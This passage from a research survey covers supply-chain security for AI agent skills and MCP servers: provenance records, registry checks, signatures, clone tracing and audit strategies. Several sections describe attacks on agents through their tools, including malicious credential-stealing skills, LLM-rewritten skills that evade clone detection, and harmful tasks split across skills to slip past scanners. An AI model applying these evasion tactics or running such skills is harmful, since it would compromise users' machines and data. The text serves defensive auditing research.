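A versioned reference points to a particular release or commit instead of the newest version. Users of `gh skill` can pin a skill to either. A commit is safer because a repository's owner can normally move a release's tag to different files. GitHub's immutable releases prevent this, but the publisher has to turn them on.

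In Claude Code, the owner of a plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to an exact commit. According to Anthropic, the marketplace's catalogue can only be pinned to a branch or tag, so a user who pins it may still receive different plugins later if the owner changes the branch. The owner can also specify a command that produces the plugin on the user's machine, and the output may change even if the command stays the same.

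The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry requires a new version string for each publication and does not allow changes to an entry's details afterwards. How reliably an entry identifies the code depends on the package type. An entry for a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, can give either a tag or a digest. A tag is less reliable because a publisher may be able to attach it to a different image later, whereas a digest is a hash of the image itself.

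A registry entry for a server packaged as MCPB, a format that bundles a server into one file, must include a hash of that file. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains that the registry does not check this hash, but clients do before installing the file. An entry for a remote server contains only its address. The operator can change the code behind that address at any time, and the entry will not show the change.

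### Registry identity checks

The MCP Registry launched in September 2025 as a "single source of truth" for MCP servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). More than a year later, its documentation still described it as a preview and warned that its data might be reset.

The Model Context Protocol registry's main protection is a check on who publishes an entry. Only someone signed in to GitHub as Alice can publish a server named `io.github.alice/weather-server`. A company can instead use its own web domain, after proving control by adding a code to the domain's settings or placing a file on its website. Only the owners of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. Ordinary members used to be able to as well, so any of them could have overwritten the organisation's servers.

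For most package types, the registry also checks that the package contains the server's name. This stops Alice from registering an entry that points to Bob's package, because Bob's package won't contain her server's name. The published rules don't include this check for MCPB files. They include only the hash and a requirement that the file's address contain "mcp".

An identity check can also fail. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw that sometimes caused the registry to skip the check for container images. A publisher could then link an entry to an image that belonged to someone else. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.7.9.

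Even when the check works, it identifies the publisher, not the author. The organisation that republished AiDex could have registered its package under its own account, and the check would have confirmed that account. This would still have helped users, who could have seen that the account did not belong to AiDex's developer.

An entry in the MCP Registry also does not show that anyone has reviewed the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves security scanning to package collections such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Model Context Protocol tells users in its moderation policy to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

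### Signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A signed build attestation is a statement that a particular build system built a package from a particular commit. The signature lets anyone confirm who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it. Someone who steals a developer's npm password and uploads a package with different code should be unable to produce a matching attestation.

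Attestations are useful for MCP servers because the files in a package often differ from those in the repository, and users can't easily compare them. Skills are usually text and scripts that don't need building, so a signature on the folder would serve much the same purpose. The MCP Registry's package rules don't require attestations or signatures. A small skill installer called gskill publishes signatures, build attestations and bills of materials with its releases, but these cover the installer, not the skills it installs.

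Madatha has proposed applying more of these methods to the files that configure coding agents. The system hashes each file and stamps the lock file using a secret key. Madatha presents this stamp only as a way to detect accidental or automated corruption, since an attacker who had the key could change a file and stamp it again. Madatha confirmed that the system caught violations introduced deliberately, but whether it helps developers in practice is still untested.

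A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. Jia and colleagues built a tool that creates one for a skill by reading its instructions, code and front matter. On 500 human-labelled skills, the tool had an F1 score of 0.95 for finding the packages, other skills and outside services each skill used. The best conventional SBOM program scored 0.58 on packages alone, because these programs mostly look for manifests.

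The resulting lists can be long. One skill, `windows-95-web-designer`, declared no packages and depended on three other skills, but through them it brought in 1,754 packages. Such a list helps to find a vulnerable component, but it doesn't show where a skill came from, because a faithful copy has the same components as its source. The tool also infers the SBOM from the skill's text afterwards, so it isn't a record that the skill's author made.

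### The Skilldex proposal

*Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) describes a package manager and registry for skills. When a user installs a skill, the package manager saves the skill's source address and the installation time in a manifest. The registry contains only descriptions and links, and the installer fetches the files from GitHub. The program is available on npm, but the paper reports no test of whether it improves security.

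Skilldex labels Anthropic's official skills "verified" and everything else "community". It also scores each skill from 0 to 100 on how closely it follows Anthropic's format. For example, a skill gets 25 points for readable front matter and 10 for a description of at least 30 words. Saha and Hemanth stress that the score does not measure quality, and neither a low score nor a "community" label prevents installation. They argue that strict rules would push people towards workarounds.

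None of the points are for naming an author, version, licence or original source, so someone could copy a skill, remove all four and still score 100. The publishing process could make attribution worse, because it takes the source address from the publisher's own repository and uses the publisher's GitHub name as the default author. A person who republished Ana's skill without editing those details could appear as its author.

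The registry also allows only one skill per name. This keeps installation commands simple, but many skills share names, so whoever registers `code-review` first will get that name. Skilldex would give users a better record of where they got a skill, but it would need another field to record where the publisher got it.

### Reconstructing copies from git history

If nobody recorded where a skill came from, researchers can look for an earlier repository that contains the same skill. Seddik did this to build his network of copied skills.

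He used the date of the first commit containing a skill as the date the repository acquired it. Forks and mirrors can include commits from before the repository existed, so he never used a date earlier than the repository's creation. He also grouped edited versions of a skill into one lineage so that a small edit wouldn't look like a new skill.

To find sources, he looked for commits that added at least ten SKILL.md files. Some of the skills in such a commit would already exist elsewhere. If a single earlier repository held at least half of those existing skills, he treated it as the source and linked the skills it had held first. He treated the remaining cases as individual adoptions and did not link them to a source.

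Seddik tested the method on 1,534 skill folders in which an installer had recorded the source and date. The method's date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases. The recorded source had held the skill earlier in 99.1% of cases, but the method named that source in only 26.7%.

The rule for choosing a source explains much of this. Suppose a developer installs 20 skills directly from their authors' repositories and commits them together, a month after a catalogue collected 15 of the same skills. The rule would identify the catalogue as the source, even if the developer had never seen it. Seddik therefore describes his links as evidence of how skills are distributed, not of who wrote them.

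The 99.1% is less impressive than it looks, because dozens of repositories may have held a popular skill earlier and only one was the source. The 26.7% may not apply to all copying. People who copy by hand may use catalogues more often than people who use an installer, in which case the method would work better on their copies. This is hard to check because those copies have no installer records.

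The dates are useful even without a reliable source, because the repositories that have the most skills in common with others may not be the main sources of those skills. When Seddik counted only the skills each repository had held first, just seven of the top 20 repositories by shared skills stayed in the top 20. Most of the others had acquired their skills late.

### Looking for the original project

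He and colleagues tried to identify the original project instead of the nearest copy. For each candidate project *p*, they calculated a score and chose the project with the highest:

score(p) = 0.35 × owner match + 0.25 × popularity + 0.20 × activity + 0.20 × known source + 0.50 × age

The owner match measures how closely the project owner's name resembles the commit author's name. Popularity is based on stars and forks, and activity on issues and proposed changes, both on a logarithmic scale. A project counts as a known source if it appears on a list of established projects. Age is the logarithm of how old the project was when the commit was made, or −1 if the project did not exist yet.

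One of the researchers checked 502 results by hand and judged 89.5% correct. This figure can't be compared directly with Seddik's 26.7%, because Seddik's test used records of the immediate source, which might itself have been a copy. He and colleagues also set the weights by hand on small samples of ordinary software. In 12 of the 53 errors, popularity was a poor guide because the projects had little activity.

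This could be a bigger problem for skills, because Seddik found almost no relationship between a repository's stars and how often others copied skills from it. A formula that favours popular projects might therefore attribute an unknown developer's skill to a famous catalogue.

How far back to trace a tool's code depends on the purpose. Someone checking for an inherited flaw needs to know the immediate source and its version, while someone seeking a licence needs to identify the original author, even if the code has been copied many times since.

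### Whether a record makes a copy safer

Judging by the age of copied files, He and colleagues found little evidence that people who keep better records have better security. Copies with a recorded source were only slightly fresher than those without one, with a Cliff's delta of −0.03. If we picked one copy of each kind at random, the documented copy would be the fresher of the two about 51.5% of the time, ignoring ties. Hardware drivers had the best records of any kind of copy, but their typical age of 155 days was the same as for copies overall.

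The researchers measured how old the files were when someone copied them, which only partly tests the claim. The main security benefit of a record should come later, when a fix appears and the holder needs to find it. The researchers did not report whether documented copies received fixes sooner.

The difference was much larger for copies linked to a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before accepting it. The median age of these files was 2 days, compared with 175 days for other copies. Review may help, but projects that regularly bring in recent changes from a source may also be more likely to use pull requests. Only 4.8% of the copies had such a link.

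A record of a tool's origin can be accurate even when the tool is dangerous. A valid signature on Anthropic's SQLite server would have correctly shown that it came from Anthropic, but would not have removed its SQL injection flaw. Criminals can also sign malware. The signature would show that every copy came from the same signer, which may help investigators, but the first victim could not tell from it that the tool was malicious.

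A record lets a company act on new information. Suppose a developer announces that versions 1.2 to 1.4 of a skill can leak passwords. A company with a record for each of its 300 skills can search for that source and those versions in minutes, then use the hashes to see which copies its staff have changed. Without records, it has to compare the text of every skill and may miss the most heavily edited ones. Somebody still has to install the fix, and Seddik found that only about a fifth of copies were updated after a later edit to their source.

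Records can help in the same way when a tool turns out to be malicious. Jia and colleagues found a repository containing copies of two skills that researchers had already reported as malware under a different account. A search for the reported account would have found the copies if the person who put them there had recorded their source, though an attacker would have good reason not to.

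## Auditing copied tools as a group

After finding a flaw in one tool, a security reviewer can inspect its clones, which may have the same flaw. Before anyone has found a flaw, the reviewer can start with the repositories that other developers copy from most, to stop dangerous tools from spreading. Identifying clones requires only a measure of similarity, but finding the most-copied repositories also requires dates, to show which repository had a tool first.

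Kim and colleagues suggest that auditors analyse cloned repositories together, especially when copies may carry a vulnerability or an unclear licence, but they did not test the idea. Two studies of skills provide some evidence, one for each approach. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of MCP servers.

### Inspecting the clones of a flagged skill

Zhu and colleagues searched their 137,470 skills for six kinds of code associated with well-known weaknesses and found such code in 938 of them. They then used their detector, SkillReuse, to list every skill with a direct clone link to one of the 938.

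Of the 938 skills, 178 had no clones. The other 760 had 16,587 links to 6,376 different skills by 2,301 authors. In 2,676 of the links (16%), the linked skill contained the same kind of code. A reviewer would therefore check about six links for each match, but the effort varies a lot with the kind of code.

| Kind of code | Starting skills | Clone links | Links with the same kind of code | Links to check per match |
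|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shells, which let an outsider control a machine | 37 | 338 | 163 (48%) | 2 |
| SQL injection text | 232 | 5,723 | 1,281 (22%) | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting text, which runs as code in a visitor's browser | 613 | 10,224 | 1,535 (15%) | 7 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 72 | 687 | 85 (12%) | 8 |
| Unsafe ways of running commands | 24 | 210 | 21 (10%) | 10 |
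| Unsafe `eval`, a function that runs text as code | 64 | 1,379 | 106 (8%) | 13 |
| All, counting each skill and link once | 938 | 16,587 | 2,676 (16%) | 6 |

Checking six links for each match is far more efficient than reading skills at random, because only about one skill in 147 contained any of the six kinds of code.

However, most of these matches are probably not vulnerabilities. The most common kinds of code in the table are attack text, which skills for security testing include on purpose. One of the 938, "Linux Privilege Escalation", has 22 clones, eight of which also contain reverse-shell commands. A security tester needs those commands, so finding them in a clone doesn't show that the clone is flawed.

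The last three kinds of code are more likely to be mistakes in the skill itself, and clones share them least often. Across the three, only about 9% of links led to a match, so tracing real flaws may take more work than the overall average suggests.

The experiment also doesn't show that following clone links finds anything a scan would miss, because Zhu and colleagues had already scanned the whole collection. If they used the same search rules on the clones, every clone that matched was already one of the 938. The 2,676 matches would then have to be links, as they write in their results section, and not skills, as they write in their introduction. At most 760 of the 6,376 related skills could then contain any of this code, so a reviewer who opened each related skill once would read at least eight for every one that matched.

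Clone links should be more useful for finding flaws that no search rule describes. Suppose a reviewer notices that a skill tells the agent to paste customer records into public bug reports. A scanner may have no rule for that, but the reviewer could read the skill's 20 or so clones in an afternoon. To test this, researchers would need to start from flaws people found by reading, then check the clones by hand.

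Much work remains after a search has found similar code, as an example from ordinary software shows. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) looked for one widely copied piece of web-server code that can expose private files. They found 40,546 projects with matching keywords, and a code scanner flagged 8,397 files. Their program tried to run each flagged file in a sandbox and attack it. Of the 4,489 files that ran, 1,756 (39%) were exploitable. They sent full reports to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw.

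### Reviewing the most-copied repositories first

Seddik used his network of copied skills to test which repositories reviewers should check first. He ranked the repositories using only data from before 1 April 2026, then evaluated the ranking against what happened afterwards. This split prevented the ranking from using copying that a reviewer in March could not have known about.

A statistical model estimated how likely developers were to choose each repository as a source, based on how many skills it held, how often others had copied from it, its stars and its age. For batches of skills, doubling the number of past copies roughly tripled the odds that a developer would choose a repository, if the other factors stayed the same.

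Seddik then simulated an audit that removed every high-risk skill from the 100 repositories with the highest scores. This would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills by other repositories. Auditing the 100 most-starred repositories would have prevented only 0.5%. The model's ranking also did better than the star ranking when he moved the split to 1 March or 1 May.

Even a ranking made in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions. Roughly half involved new skills, which a reviewer could not have removed in advance. The model therefore achieved about 60% of what this kind of audit could.

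"High-risk" here describes what a skill can do, not whether it is malicious, so the 14.9% is not a share of attacks. Seddik flagged a skill if it included programs to run, approved tools in advance or told the agent to do something risky. Many useful skills do these things, and flagged skills had reached 28.6% of repositories. In a test on 200 skills, 98.3% of the flagged skills had such a capability, but the test did not measure how many were dangerous. A real reviewer would keep most of them, and the benefit of the review would depend on whether the dangerous ones spread in the same way as the rest.

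The simulation also assumes that a developer who couldn't find a skill in one repository wouldn't copy it from another. And it relies on Seddik's reconstructed links, which often point to a large catalogue instead of the real source. If a developer copied a skill from somewhere else, removing it from the catalogue wouldn't have prevented the copy. The 14.9% may therefore be too high. The comparison with stars relies on the same links, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the entire thirty-fold difference.

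Reviewers can use this approach without the full model. Counting how often others had copied from each repository identified four times as many later copies as counting stars did, and Seddik recommends this count. He found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual repositories in the first week, so he thinks reviewers have weeks to act. The approach doesn't protect people who install a dangerous skill on its first day, since the network contains only public repositories.

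### Stars, downloads and badges

Most of the evidence suggests that a tool's popularity is not a reliable sign that it is safe, though people often treat it as one. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, a follow-up to Trend Micro's sweep of MCP repositories, compared the security findings for 9,695 servers with information from four directories. The average number of findings per server hardly changed with the number of stars, and it was about the same for servers with and without a directory's verification badge.

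A badge can mean that someone scanned the code, but it can also mean only that the owner proved their identity or that the server has enough stars and visitors. These criteria probably don't all predict safer code.

TrendAI sells protection for MCP servers, so it benefits if customers distrust stars and badges. Its findings also come from the earlier AI sweep, in which people checked only a sample by hand. But false alarms could hide a large difference between popular and unpopular servers only if they were more common in one group than the other.

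*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found no correlation between stars and security findings. One reason is that popular servers often have more code, which gives a scanner more to flag. Once the analysis allowed for code size and other factors, popularity had a modest protective effect. Stars might therefore help a little in choosing between two servers of similar size.

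The results for skills are mixed. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one scanner flagged 21.4% of skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, compared with 19.3% of all the skills checked on skills.sh. Among skills with more than 1,000 installs, the share was 16.2%. *SkillProbe* (2026) found similar results at every level of popularity among the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, but this comparison leaves out unpopular skills.

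The best evidence that stars indicate safer skills comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which found vulnerabilities in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars and 46.1% of those from less popular ones. The difference may reflect closer scrutiny by users, but a user who relied on stars would still choose a vulnerable skill about a third of the time.

Stars are more useful for judging how many people a flaw might affect. If a reviewer finds the same flaw in two servers, it makes sense to contact the owner of the more popular one first.

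In TrendAI's data, servers with no recorded commits had the most findings on average. TrendAI thinks many of them are mirrors or forks that inherited flaws from their source. This is plausible, but TrendAI didn't trace the flaws, and some of the repositories may be wrongly indexed.

### Groups that are too large to review

A group can quickly become too large if a reviewer keeps following links from each clone to its own clones. SkillReuse joined 61,651 skills into one group this way. In their tracing experiment, Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by following links only to direct clones, which gave an average of about 22 links for each skill that had any.

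An automated check can shorten the list before a person reads it. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare each flagged skill with the rest of its repository, for about one cent per skill. At that price, checking all 6,376 skills from the tracing experiment would cost about $62.

Automated checks are cheap enough for a marketplace to run on every tool. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills for an estimated $34. Their program uses a small language model's attention to select five passages from each skill and a larger model to classify them. Grouping copied tools therefore saves little on scanning. It is more useful for deciding which tools people should review, because human review is much slower. When two of the researchers reviewed 359 of the flagged skills, 121 cases remained in dispute.

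Reviewers can also save time by reading identical copies only once, provided that the whole folders match and not just the SKILL.md files. However, the saving may be small. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several public collections of malicious skills and found 7,539 distinct texts among 8,414 records. Looser matching grouped these texts into 4,588 families, but the researchers warn that skills in the same family may contain different attacks, so reading one skill from each would not be enough.

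Wang and colleagues found 34 texts that were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another. A reviewer who applies one decision to every copy of a text therefore has to be sure of it, because a mistake would affect all the copies.

### Safe tools in suspicious groups

Treating a whole group as dangerous because of one member would condemn many safe tools. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of skills on skills.sh were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Larger groups are more likely to contain a flagged tool. If ten harmless tools each had an independent 19% chance of a false alarm, at least one would be flagged 88% of the time.

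The initial warning may also be wrong. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills and together flagged 8,402, but 72% of these were flagged by only one scanner, and only 33 were flagged by all five. If reviewers audited the clones of every flagged skill, they would check copies of many harmless skills.

Resemblance to known malware can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues trained a program to recognise malicious skills by their words, then tested it on collections not used in training. It flagged 95.6% of the malicious skills, but also 62.4% of the harmless ones. Related skills share much of their vocabulary whether or not they contain an attack. For example, the skills that the ClawHavoc attackers altered closely resembled legitimate ones.

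Checking the repository that contains a tool can also clear the tool of suspicion. A command that looks alarming in a skill may make sense if the repository contains a program that needs it. Holzbauer and colleagues used their repository check on 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

That figure is probably too reassuring. A skill stayed on the list only if its repository also looked suspicious, so an attacker could avoid detection by putting a malicious skill in an ordinary-looking project. The model also read only short extracts from each repository. Two people examined 18 of the repositories and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 18% of the repositories could still be harmful.

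### Rewritten copies and new tools

Clone detection misses some heavily altered copies, and an attacker can have a language model rewrite a malicious skill until it no longer resembles the original. But the rewritten skill may still contact the same server, so a reviewer can search for the server's address.

Etteib and colleagues found five groups of malicious skills this way. The skills in each group appeared to come from independent authors but led to the same attacker-controlled domain. The groups contained only two to five skills each, 19 in total. An attacker can register a new domain for every skill, so this method works best against attackers who reuse domains.

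Reviewers can also link skills by the account that published them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 247 of them to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. A single account had published about 193 of those 247 (78%). After confirming that one of that account's skills was malicious, a reviewer could have found the others by checking everything else it had published, however the skills were worded.

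Links between accounts and tools can also help auditors find honest mistakes. TrendAI describes a developer with more than 40 MCP servers for cryptocurrency trading, 13 of which had a total of 101 security findings. A developer who makes a mistake in one server may well repeat it in the next, even if the code is new. Kim and colleagues left out pairs of repositories by the same developer because they wanted to measure copying between developers, but a security audit should include those pairs.

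These links don't help with a new tool by an unknown author. About a third of the skills Zhu and colleagues compared had no clones, and roughly half of the later high-risk adoptions in Seddik's test involved new skills. Reviewing only groups would miss these tools, so marketplaces still need to scan each new tool when it arrives.

### What to check in each tool

Auditing tools as a group can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single tool. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the directories skills.sh and SkillsDirectory listed 121 skills whose addresses led to seven repositories with abandoned account names. An attacker could have registered those names and put malicious skills at the same addresses. The researchers found this by checking the seven repositories, and scanning the existing text of the 121 skills would not have revealed it. They reserved the names to protect users and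 told the directories.

Once a reviewer has a list of related tools, most of the remaining questions need a separate answer for each one.

| Question | What links between tools can show | What to check in each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the flaw? | Which tools to open first | The code or instruction in its own files |
| Can an attacker reach the flaw? | Very little | Its settings, sources of input and access |
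| Has the copier changed it? | Which version to compare it with, if the source is known | Every edit, including new scripts and permissions |
| Is it malicious? | Shared accounts, servers or commands | What it does when an agent uses it |
| May people reuse it? | Who probably wrote it | Whether the licence and notice are present and correct |

Checking the copier's changes is especially important because they may add risky code that the original lacks. Some of the forks that Wu and colleagues studied, for example, had added references to passwords or other private files. A reviewer who approved the original and assumed that every copy was safe would miss these additions.

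The reviewer also has to consider which tools people install together. Wang and colleagues cite research in which attackers split a harmful task across several skills, so that scanners inspecting each skill separately could miss it. These skills don't need to be similar, so a clone graph may not connect them. A company can look for such combinations by listing the tools on each machine and checking what they could do together.
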